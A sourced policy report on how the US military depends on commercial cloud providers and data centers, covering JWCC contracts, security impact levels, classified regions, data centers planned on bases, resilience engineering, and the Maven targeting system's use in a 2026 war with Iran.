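# Military dependence on commercial cloud and data centers as shared targets

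## How military cloud computing works and what it means to disarm a rival

Military cloud computing means running an armed force's software and storing its data in large shared data centers instead of on machines at each base or headquarters. Much of it now uses the commercial cloud, which is computing and storage that a company rents to many customers at once from its own data centers. The Pentagon has a contract worth up to $9 billion, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Armed forces rent computing because modern operations produce more sensor data than militaries can handle alone. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that only commercial providers can currently manage computing on the scale that military AI requires.

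Military use of commercial clouds puts military work in or near buildings that also serve banks, hospitals and AI developers. In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centers in wartime. Some strategists want states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A strike on a data center meant to stop a rival's AI work could also damage the rival's ability to fight back. If the rival's government believes it has, it may treat the strike as the start of a larger war, whatever the attacker intended. Whether the strike does that damage depends largely on engineering, particularly where copies of a military program are stored and how quickly its users can switch to them.

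### One database, from the screen to the buildings

In an invented but ordinary case, a logistics officer at an American air base in Germany keeps a database of aircraft spare parts. The data is sensitive but unclassified, and the officer's unit rents machines for it in GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) that serves American government customers.

When the officer looks up a fuel pump, the request crosses the Pentagon's unclassified network and then a Cloud Access Point, a gateway that joins the military network to a commercial provider's. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) requires this gateway for all sensitive unclassified data in commercial clouds, according to McFarland's 2019 article *DISA ensures cloud security is on par with DOD’s physical data centers*. There are few of these gateways. The data-analysis company Splunk, which offers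 a service for military customers in GovCloud, lists them only in "Central and West", and traffic must go through one of them even when the data is in the east.

The gateway leads to a region, which is a provider's group of data centers in one geographic area. Each region runs largely independently of the provider's other regions. AWS (2024) reports that each of its regions has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are within about 100 kilometers of each other, so data can cross between them in a few thousandths of a second, but they are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not reach two of them.

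That short distance makes it possible to keep an exact second copy of the database. When the officer records that a mechanic has taken the pump, the main database writes the entry in one zone while a standby database writes it in another. According to AWS's *Multi-AZ DB instance deployments for Amazon RDS*, this is synchronous replication, and it can slow each entry slightly.

Customers can also keep a copy in another region, hundreds or thousands of kilometers away, but they have to arrange it. AWS, for example, keeps data only in the region where the customer created it unless the customer copies it elsewhere or turns on a service that does. Waiting for the distant region to confirm each entry would slow the system, so the distant copy usually runs slightly behind. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* gives a typical lag of under a second for one of its databases. If the original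 region is destroyed, any entries not yet copied are lost.

A replica copies every change to the original, including mistakes, so if an intruder deletes the parts list, the standby loses it too. The unit therefore also needs a backup, which preserves the data as it stood at a certain time.

All of this depends on a control plane, the software that creates, moves and manages everything running in a cloud. To start a new server, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, attaches storage and sets permissions. An ordinary lookup does not involve the control plane. AWS deliberately separates managing servers from running them, so a server that is already running can stay up, or even restart, without the control plane.

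### What each loss takes away

If a zone has several data centers and loses one, the others take over its work, and the loss may go unnoticed. An academic told Fortune (2026) that this happens seamlessly every day, but warned that a zone that loses several buildings may not have enough capacity left for all the work. A zone with only one building fails if that building is lost.

When a zone fails, the standby database in the neighboring zone takes over, but the servers that run the parts program can be replaced immediately only if someone has paid for spares. In AWS's example, a program that needs six servers could place two in each of three zones, but losing a zone would leave it with four. To keep six running without starting any new machines, the customer has to pay for three in each zone, or nine in all, which is 50 percent more than it needs on a normal day. Those spares cover the loss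 of only one zone. After Iran's drone strikes of March 2026, an Amazon notice quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* listed two of the three zones in the Emirates as "significantly impaired".

The loss of a whole region destroys every copy inside it. Recovery then depends on what was prepared in a second region, and AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* describes four levels of preparation.

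| Preparation | What already exists in the second region | Recent data lost | Time to resume work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Backups only | Hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Pilot light | A live copy of the data, with no servers running | Minutes | Tens of minutes |
| Warm standby | A small working version of the whole system | Seconds | Minutes |
| Active-active | A full system already serving users | Almost none | Possibly none |

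These are a vendor's planning targets, and they assume that the customer has rehearsed the switch and that the second region has spare machines. AWS advises customers on the middle two levels to consider reserving capacity. This advice matters more in war than after a flood, because everyone else in the affected region will want the same machines at the same time.

A September 2025 fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, showed what happens when systems lack standby servers and backups. The site was government-owned, not commercial cloud, but the same principle applies. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025), only 28 of the site's 647 systems had a standby server, and none of the 96 that burned did. Engineers had restored 110 systems a week later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*,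 but officials' shared file store, about 858 terabytes, had no backup and was permanently lost.

A control-plane failure, by contrast, can disrupt service without any loss of data. In October 2025, two automated programs at AWS interfered with each other and left the network address of an important database service in Northern Virginia blank. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that servers already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones for about fourteen hours because the software that assigns physical machines relied on the database service. Customers of one data-analysis service in regions around the world also could not run queries with their usual credentials for over an hour, because a defect made the service use the login system in Virginia.

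A recovery plan for the parts database is therefore much safer if it keeps servers running in a second region than if it starts them after the disaster. An attacker who knocked out a zone and the control plane together could leave a customer with intact data but no machines to use it on. The gateway is another weak point, because if the Cloud Access Points fail, the officer in Germany cannot open the database even if every copy is intact.

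### Three kinds of site

The buildings that might hold military work, or that someone worried about AI might target, fall roughly into three types: general commercial data centers, classified cloud regions and large AI training sites.

General commercial data centers serve anyone who pays. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026) note in *In the Line of Fire* that software alone may separate a military customer's data from a civilian's on the same physical equipment. Companies plan these sites around natural disasters and hackers, and UNIDIR notes that they were not designed with military attack in mind. Government regions such as GovCloud fall between general commercial data centers and military-only ones, and military and civilian work is mixed there partly by choice. Microsoft reserves two regions for the Pentagon and has three others that the Pentagon shares with civilian agencies and state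 and local governments. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government* (2024 version) steers new military work to the shared regions because they offer 150 approved services, compared with 60 in the reserved ones.

Classified regions are cloud regions that a company builds for secret government data and keeps off the public internet. Banks and hospitals do not rent space in them. Companies also build more than one. Microsoft's *Accelerate classified missions with unparalleled connectivity* describes three regions for Secret data, more than 500 miles apart, and AWS opened its second Secret region in October 2025 (AWS, 2025). AWS quotes the US Army's chief information officer calling the new region a "highly resilient backup site" for combat-essential applications.

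A state trying to slow a rival's AI work would most likely hit large AI training sites. Training builds an AI model by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting its internal numbers. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. An AI data center contains mainly these chips, used for training, inference or both. The Intercept (2026) describes an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped build Claude, an Anthropic model that reportedly sped up American airstrikes on Iran.

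A strike on the Indiana site need not have slowed a single airstrike. A finished model is a set of files, and once a copy sits in a classified region it can answer questions there whether or not the place that trained it is still standing. The attacker would have delayed the next model and left the military with the present one. The separation also holds at the level of software. AWS groups its regions into partitions, with the commercial regions in one and GovCloud in another, and each partition has its own login system, so a failure of the Virginia login system should stop at the boundary. (The same boundary blocks an escape route, since AWS's tools for copying data between regions do not work across it.)

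The separation can fail in several ways. Classified and civilian systems may share a building, since Google says even Top Secret work "can operate within" the data centers it manages, according to The Intercept. A training site might itself do military work, such as adjusting a model to recognise targets or running military inference on its chips. Customers who leave a damaged commercial region may take up the spare machines that a military user in the same partition was counting on. AI and military computing sites are also starting to merge. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity inside its government and classified regions. Attacking that capacity to set back AI development would therefore mean attacking a military computing site.

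### Disarming a rival

The terms used to judge such an attack come from nuclear strategy. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with great force after an enemy strikes first. A disarming strike is meant to remove the victim's ability to retaliate.

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear missiles in silos and 20 more on a submarine hidden at sea. An enemy that destroys every silo has not disarmed the state, because it can still retaliate with the other 20 missiles. An enemy that expects this has little reason to attack. Now suppose the submarine can receive its launch order only from one radio station on the coast. Although the station holds no warheads, destroying it along with the silos would prevent retaliation about as well as sinking the submarine. The station is a retaliatory asset, meaning anything a state needs to strike back after an attack.

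If a station that communicates with a submarine also broadcasts the weather to fishing boats, an enemy that bombs it to stop the broadcasts also cuts off the submarine. The victim cannot tell which of the two the enemy intended. Strategists use the term entanglement when one system serves two purposes, so that an attack on one also harms the other.

A data center can play the part of the radio station, but many would not. If the spare-parts database disappeared, no missile would stay in its silo that night. Aircraft would start to miss repairs after some days or weeks, which could hurt a long conventional war and would hardly matter to a nuclear reply within the hour. A system that passes orders or picks targets would be another story, unless the forces that use it have something to fall back on. Some do, at least on paper. AWS rents out racks of servers that can stand on a customer's own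 premises and go on running if they lose contact with their region, although they cannot easily start anything new. Herzinger (2026), in *Gathering Clouds*, reports that a planned Pentagon cloud program would require devices in the field to keep working when cut off, and data centers at least 400 miles apart on separate power grids. (Herzinger works for Microsoft, which would gain from more such contracts.)

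Three questions follow for any strike on a data center, real or threatened.

1. Was military work in the building? Outsiders can seldom tell. UNIDIR found no public information on whether the Amazon sites that Iran hit in the Gulf were supporting military operations, and a lawyer whom The Intercept interviewed said that even providers may not know what a given site supports.
2. Could the work move in time? That takes a copy outside the damaged area, machines to run it on and a working connection for the users. "In time" means before the forces need it, which may be minutes for air defense and weeks for spare parts.
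3. Did the ability to fight back depend on it? Military work may have been in the building, and may have been lost for good, while the missiles, crews and orders needed for a reply went through other channels.

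## The Pentagon's commercial cloud contracts and classified regions

Contracts and security rules show a good deal about which American military work could share a building with civilian customers, but much less about which work actually does.

### From JEDI to the Unified Cloud Marketplace

The Pentagon first tried to buy most of its cloud computing from a single company. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, known as JEDI, which could have run for ten years and cost up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to the company had tainted the decision. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, before the courts had decided the case. It said its needs had changed and it would look for more than one supplier.

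That search produced JWCC. The Pentagon chose the contract's four companies in December 2022, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*. The four companies share a $9 billion ceiling, and the Pentagon has not committed to spending all of it. To buy computing, a military office issues a task order, an order for a particular job under JWCC's general terms, and the companies can compete for it. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Quality Assurance Surveillance Plan* (2021), a guide for the officials who check the companies' work, describes a three-year base period with two optional one-year extensions. If the Pentagon uses both, the contract will last until December 2027.

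In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*, a DISA official put total orders at more than $3 billion. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, puts the total at more than $3.9 billion by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, an account of a 2026 conference, quotes JWCC's program manager, Alee Long, putting the life-cycle value of more than 200 task orders at "just over $7 million". That figure cannot be right as printed, because one order from the Missile Defense Agency is worth nearly $400 million. Long may have meant billion, in which case the orders placed so far would eventually use up most of the ceiling.

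DISA is already buying a successor, which it first called JWCC Next and now calls the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. According to a notice republished by FedOps, DISA is dividing it into three contracts: one for hyperscalers (the few companies with the largest clouds), one for other cloud services and software, and one for small businesses and newer firms. DISA asked for bids on the hyperscaler contract in September 2026. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, reports a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years and a deadline of October 6. According to DefenseScoop, officials expected to make the award in early 2027 and to let the old and new contracts overlap while customers moved.

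Some of the new terms could help military work survive an attack. The hyperscalers would have to let customers move data and programs out in standard formats, which would make it easier to switch suppliers after a disaster. They would also have to supply equipment that works when connections are poor or severed. The contracts for smaller firms would probably spread military work across more buildings, making it harder for an outsider to map.

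### Impact levels

The impact level (IL) of military work largely determines what can share a building with it. The level is a number that reflects how sensitive the data is and how much the military depends on it. DISA's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide uses levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them. Top Secret work has no impact level and follows separate, stricter rules.

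| Level | Typical data | Who may use the same hardware | How users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other data of low sensitivity | Any customer | Public internet |
| IL4 | Controlled but unclassified data, such as personnel records | Other customers, with stronger software barriers between them | Pentagon's unclassified network, through a gateway |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified data, including data that missions depend on | Federal government customers only | Pentagon's unclassified network, through a gateway |
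| IL6 | Data classified up to Secret | Federal government customers with classified work only | Pentagon's Secret network |

Every level requires logical separation, meaning software keeps customers apart even when they share a machine. IL5 and IL6 also require physical separation, meaning different machines. At IL6, those machines must also be in a facility the government has cleared for classified work.

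Servers reserved for federal customers can meet the IL5 rule even if they share a building with a bank's servers. DISA can also accept other measures at IL5 if it judges that they protect the data equally well. Google took this second approach, using software to control which machines and employees can handle government data inside its ordinary American regions. Amazon and Microsoft built separate government regions.

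The levels exist to stop spying and leaks, and a design that does this well may offer no protection against a missile. Encryption prevents customers in the same data center from reading each other's files, but they all lose their servers if the building collapses.

Long told the AFCEA conference that IL5 and IL6 account for the majority of the work under JWCC. Most JWCC work should therefore have either its own hardware or a DISA-approved substitute. AFCEA gives no percentage and does not say whether Long was counting orders, dollars or computing. A bare majority would leave much military work at levels where civilian customers can use the same machines.

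### Secret and Top Secret regions

Commercial providers had little reason to build clouds for classified data before the military asked for them. All four JWCC companies now offer such clouds, in different forms.

Amazon has run classified cloud regions the longest. It opened a Top Secret region for American intelligence agencies in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. It added a second Top Secret region in 2021, more than 1,000 miles from the first, and a second Secret region in October 2025.

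Microsoft has three Secret regions and opened Top Secret regions in 2021. Oracle's National Security Regions, which are for Secret and Top Secret work, have no connection to the internet. Oracle also has three regions, named after Ashburn, Chicago and Phoenix, reserved for the Pentagon's sensitive unclassified work. It has commercial regions in all three places too, so the military and civilian machines are in the same metropolitan areas, though not necessarily in the same buildings.

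Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, that can run with no link to the internet or Google's own network. It comes as racks of equipment that can be installed in a government building, a contractor's building or a data center that Google manages. The number of Google's classified regions is therefore a poor guide to where its classified customers keep their work.

The distances that the companies publish, such as Amazon's 1,000 miles and Microsoft's 500, are between classified regions. They do not show how far a classified region is from the nearest ordinary data center. A classified building could stand alone in a desert, or it could sit on the edge of a commercial campus and share the campus's substation. An attack on a shared substation could cut power to both, although the classified building would presumably have its own generators.

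### What the Missile Defense Agency and the Navy bought

The Missile Defense Agency develops and tests systems for shooting down missiles. In 2026 it awarded Amazon a JWCC task order worth $397,588,352 over two and a half years, or about $159 million a year. Amazon was the only bidder, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026).

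The order covers basic cloud services, such as processors, storage, networks and databases, along with AI tools. It also covers cross-domain solutions, which are controlled links that pass approved data between networks of different classification. The work spans IL5, Secret and Top Secret, and some of it belongs to special access programs, which limit information to a short list of named people who hold the right clearance. None of it is at IL2 or IL4, where any civilian customer could share the hardware.

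The damage to American missile defense from losing this computing would depend on what the agency uses it for. The notice lists research, development and testing, and an effort called Next-Generation Missile Defense. If those are the only uses, destroying the servers would delay future weapons without affecting interceptors already in service. But the notice also mentions the agency's "functions, and mission sets", which is vague enough to include software that helps track or engage a real missile. The notice does not name any sites or divide the money among the classification levels, so most of the order could be either Top Secret or IL5.

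The agency also describes its cloud as hybrid, meaning it combines rented computing with its own machines. Some of the work might therefore continue on the agency's machines if Amazon's failed, but the notice does not indicate how much.

The Navy has spread its orders more widely. In December 2025 it announced awards to Google and Oracle (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*). The orders buy "landing zones", which are accounts preconfigured with the required security controls, so that a Navy or Marine Corps office can start using the cloud without building those controls itself. They cover data up to IL6 and include equipment that can run in the field without an outside connection. In June 2026 the Navy announced orders with all four JWCC companies, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. Each company now has a single order for the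 whole department, which brings larger discounts and makes spending easier to track.

The Navy also expects the arrangement to reduce its dependence on any single point of failure. It does so for the department as a whole, since an outage at Oracle would not stop programs running at Amazon, but it protects any one program much less. A maintenance database built with Amazon's tools would have to be adapted before it could run at Google, even if the Navy already had an account there. The announcements do not identify any program that the Navy has adapted in this way, and they give no values or locations.

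The field equipment may matter more in the first hours after an attack, because a ship that carries its own programs and data can keep working until the data is out of date. The Navy has not published how many ships have this equipment or what runs on it.

Both customers are buying cloud capacity, and neither set of notices identifies the programs that run on it. This matters because the same rented servers could hold a targeting system, such as the Pentagon's Maven, or a payroll system.

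### Private data centers on military bases

The contracts above put military work in companies' data centers. The armed forces are now inviting companies to build data centers on military land, where their owners would serve commercial customers and the military from the same site.

The Air Force offered land on five bases in October 2025, and the Army followed with four. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) lists both groups. The Air Force later added three sites in Alaska, according to *以土地换算力* ("Land for computing power"), a Chinese account by 李 that draws partly on the Financial Times. In November 2026 the Army offered land on nine bases, which *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) describes. Two of the nine, Fort Hood and Fort Bragg, were also on the Army's earlier list.

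| Offer | Bases | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, from October 2025 | Arnold (Tennessee), Edwards (California), McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst (New Jersey), Davis-Monthan (Arizona), Robins (Georgia); later Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear (Alaska) | Private AI data centers on unused land |
| Army, January 2026 notice | Fort Bliss and Fort Hood (Texas), Fort Bragg (North Carolina), Dugway (Utah) | 50-year leases, with rent in cash or in kind |
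| Army, November 2026 | Lewis-McChord (Washington), Fort Bragg, Pine Bluff (Arkansas), Fort Hood, Fort McCoy (Wisconsin), Fort Rucker (Alabama), Blue Grass (Kentucky), Tooele (Utah), Sierra (California) | 25-year leases that can be extended; every project must include a power plant |

Fort Bliss and Dugway are furthest along. In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and the data center company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) emphasizes that neither deal was final. The companies would pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centers. The Army hoped computing would begin at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal 2029.

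The Army's request for proposals, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), sets the rent at no less than the land's market value. An Army spokesperson said in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* that the Army would take this rent as computing capacity, and that the developers could sell the rest commercially. The request also requires each project to be viable even if the Army commits no money. A developer therefore has to plan on sharing the site with enough paying civilian customers to support it.

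At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the capacity and the military would have a more secure portion, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Army officials described a first stage of about 100 megawatts of computing and a complex that would need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029, more than the local utility's entire generating capacity. The base's commander said such a site could hold the database of every soldier's pay and entitlements. The Washington Times (2026) reports uses closer to combat for the Army's share, namely weapons that rely on AI and systems that help commanders make decisions. An attack meant to stop commercial AI work at Fort Bliss could disrupt any of these military uses, depending on what the Army puts there and how far apart the two portions are.

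The November offer would also tie the sites to their bases through backup power. Developers must be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. A rival that bombed the power plant to shut down an AI data center could therefore also destroy the base's emergency electricity supply. The base might need that supply most during such an attack, because an enemy willing to attack a power plant on a base might also attack the public grid.

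Fort Bliss's commander argues that the military has to protect its servers and that a base is a good place to do so. Guards and fences would make it harder for a saboteur to get in, but they would do little against a long-range missile, and an enemy already has reasons to aim missiles at a large Army base. Civilian customers' data would also move closer to a military target, although the law of armed conflict requires states to keep civilian and military sites apart where feasible.

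Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, raised concerns about the physical danger in May 2026. In *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center* (2026), she objected that the proposed site was right by the base's fence, next to homes, and that the Army had not finished assessing how to protect it. She asked the Army to consider moving the site and to give her a classified briefing on the threats. Army representatives had told her that sites deeper inside the base could interfere with training and testing. The problem may recur elsewhere, since Nieberg found that the land offered at Fort Hood included an area within half a mile of homes and businesses.

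Most of the later objections in Congress concerned other issues. In June, House appropriators added language to the defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers on bases, as Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026) relays a July 25 Politico report that members were trying to slow the program because of the water and electricity it would consume. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, proposed amendments to the annual defense policy bill to check the program before it grew. One provision under discussion would make the Pentagon brief Congress on the effects on nearby communities before construction, and another would require annual public reports. Mike Levin, another California Democrat, complained that the Pentagon had not properly briefed members on its plans.

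The House also addressed the origin of the equipment in the defense policy bill it passed in July. A provision from Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, would bar companies on leased military land from using certain foreign-made chips and circuit boards that the Pentagon considers a security risk, according to *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*, a Newsmax report reposted by BenLurkin (2026). The Army had objected to similar proposals in June. In *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026), Bloomberg Government reported that a senior official argued then that American factories did not yet make some of the necessary parts.

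Community impact reports could show how large these sites are and how much power they use, but they would be less likely to show what the military runs inside them.

### How much military work shares a building

Some American military work almost certainly shares buildings with civilian customers. The rules allow this at IL2 and IL4, and Google's design allows it at IL5. If Long's description of JWCC is right, IL2 and IL4 make up less than half of the work under that contract. It is harder to tell how much IL5 work shares buildings, because some of it runs in regions reserved for the Pentagon and some may run a few meters from commercial servers.

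Whether military computing shares sites with AI development is harder to establish. Fort Bliss is the clearest plan for putting both on one site, but Carlyle had not signed a lease when the Army described the plan. Ordinary cloud regions also contain AI chips, so a military customer at a lower impact level could be in the same building as a company training a model. The contracts and task orders don't show how often that happens.

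Secret and Top Secret work generally uses the same supplier as civilian customers but runs on separate machines. Because they share a supplier, they also share some risks. A flaw in Amazon's software could affect both its commercial and classified regions, and after a large attack both sets of customers might compete for the same replacement chips and engineers. But a missile that hit one of Amazon's commercial data centers would not ordinarily destroy a Secret database unless the classified machines were in the same building.

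The Pentagon has also kept some computing of its own. Perez reports that DISA runs ten data centers in the United States and abroad and a private cloud called Stratus, which it is extending to more overseas sites. A strike on a commercial provider would leave these intact, although programs that use both commercial and DISA systems might still malfunction.

The share of American military computing in each of these groups has not been published, but the Pentagon should be able to work out much of it for JWCC. The Defense Information Systems Agency's plan requires each company to report every month how much of its total use and capacity JWCC accounts for. The reports must also break down JWCC's network traffic by availability zone and count the processors still free in each zone. After a strike on an American data center, officials in Washington could use those reports, which the attacker probably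 lacked when choosing the target, to estimate how much military work the damaged zone had held and whether other zones had room for it.

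## American command, intelligence and logistics software that runs in the cloud

Losing a data center hurts an armed force only as much as the force needs the programs it runs. Two large American military systems in the cloud are the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to find and strike targets, and Cloud One, which runs many of the Air Force's personnel, supply and maintenance programs.

### How Maven turns a video feed into a strike

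Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to use AI to search drone video. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching the footage. Software that spotted objects was not enough, because analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced Google and built the platform that combines those screens.

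If a drone films a truck carrying a missile launcher, the video goes over a communications link to a server, where a computer-vision model recognises the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst checks the identification. Maven then shows the launcher on a map with anything other sensors have detected nearby, such as radar returns or intercepted signals. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since.

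If an officer decides the launcher is worth hitting, the software lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks one, sends the order from the same screen and watches the result on video. Stanley has said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection between them by hand.

In Maven, analysts can use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to ask questions in ordinary English, summarise documents or look for patterns in thousands of detections. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also recommends weapons, taking account of stock levels and how each weapon performed against similar targets.

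One of these parts can fail while others keep working. If the language model failed, the analyst should still have the map and the yellow boxes. If the link failed, the drone might still be filming, but the launcher would stop appearing on a distant commander's screen.

### Maven's users, servers and AI models

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in a talk that the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Every combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare) was using it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Since October 1, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to give their staff Maven accounts.

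Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the Maven Smart System has unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions. A Marine Corps message describes it as government-owned and contractor-operated, but doesn't specify who owns the data centers it runs in. Amazon and Microsoft have both supplied technology for Maven. The classified versions presumably run in companies' classified cloud regions, on government sites or both. If so, a strike on an ordinary commercial data center would probably not hit the classified versions, although it might hit the unclassified one.

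The language models come from commercial AI companies. Anthropic's Claude came first because Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered its contractors to remove Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

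Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. Maven survived the loss of its supplier, but President Trump's order had given agencies six months to make the change. A sudden loss would be harder to absorb, because connecting a new model to a classified system takes a lot of work, according to Michael. Now that Maven has two suppliers, the failure of one model should matter less, unless both models run on the same machines.

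A lawsuit in Mississippi shows how the Pentagon regards one of the sites where these models are trained. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI over 27 gas turbines that power its Colossus data centers, arguing that the company had no permit for them. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. Stanley said in a statement for the department that Maven used Grok for targeting and intelligence, and that its users processed nearly two billion tokens (roughly 1.5 billion words) a day on the Top Secret network. He argued that if the turbines stopped, xAI would lose capacity to train later versions of Grok and the Pentagon would be less able to keep pace with adversaries (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*).

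His argument was about future models, and the copy of Grok on the Top Secret network would presumably keep working if Colossus went offline. But a rival that wanted a military reason to attack Colossus could now cite an American official's sworn statement.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley's court statement gives 2,000 targets in 96 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures are consistent with one another and show that the first day was exceptional.

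It is harder to tell how many of those strikes Maven made possible. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what American forces could do before Maven, but it doesn't give the earlier figure. The best evidence on staffing comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. But people in an exercise don't have to handle everything else that a headquarters deals with in a war. An unnamed official at the Pentagon's mapping agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting another five times faster. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran.

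Grok's part in the opening strikes is also unclear. The passage quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* attributes the 2,000 strikes to Maven and credits Grok with making operations more efficient, though some headlines credited Grok with the strikes themselves. Reports from the time name Claude as the model in use. Stanley made the quoted statement to help keep xAI's power plant running.

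Besides software, the strikes needed aircraft, tankers and bombs, and planners had probably picked many of the fixed targets, such as air bases and headquarters, before the war began. If Maven had failed on the first morning, many of that day's strikes could still have gone ahead. Losing it would have mattered more over the following days, when planners needed to find launchers that had moved and decide what to hit again.

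By July Maven had fewer targets left to find. The American commander in the region told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iran was still striking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

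Speed also did not make the list reliable. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's count. Media reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings.

### Logistics and Cloud One

Maven is also moving into logistics. Stanley said in September that it now supports supply, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said the military was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do to prepare for a fight lasting 90, 120 or 180 days.

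Much of the Air Force's logistics software runs in Cloud One, a shared platform that the service started in 2017. Cloud One is built on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It hosts scores of programs, including ones for pay, personnel records and maintenance.

One of them, the Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System, tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations worldwide. If it failed, crews could still count the stock at their own base by hand, but the regional headquarters would no longer know which bases had bombs to spare. At 340 targets a day, that could become serious within a week or two, though this is an inference and depends on how much each base had in stock when the system failed.

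Cloud One also hosts Cloud-Based Command and Control, a program much closer to combat. It combines radar and other air defense data from across North America into one picture of the sky for operators, who might need it within minutes. A pay system and an air defense system therefore depend on the same platform, even if they run on different companies' machines.

### The Cloud One breach

Citing five unnamed sources, Reuters reported on November 27, 2026, that hackers had broken into the US Air Force's Cloud One computing platform (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the sources said staff had discovered the intrusion within the previous month or so, while upgrading the system. One said investigators had called in Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, to assess the damage. The Air Force declined to discuss the breach.

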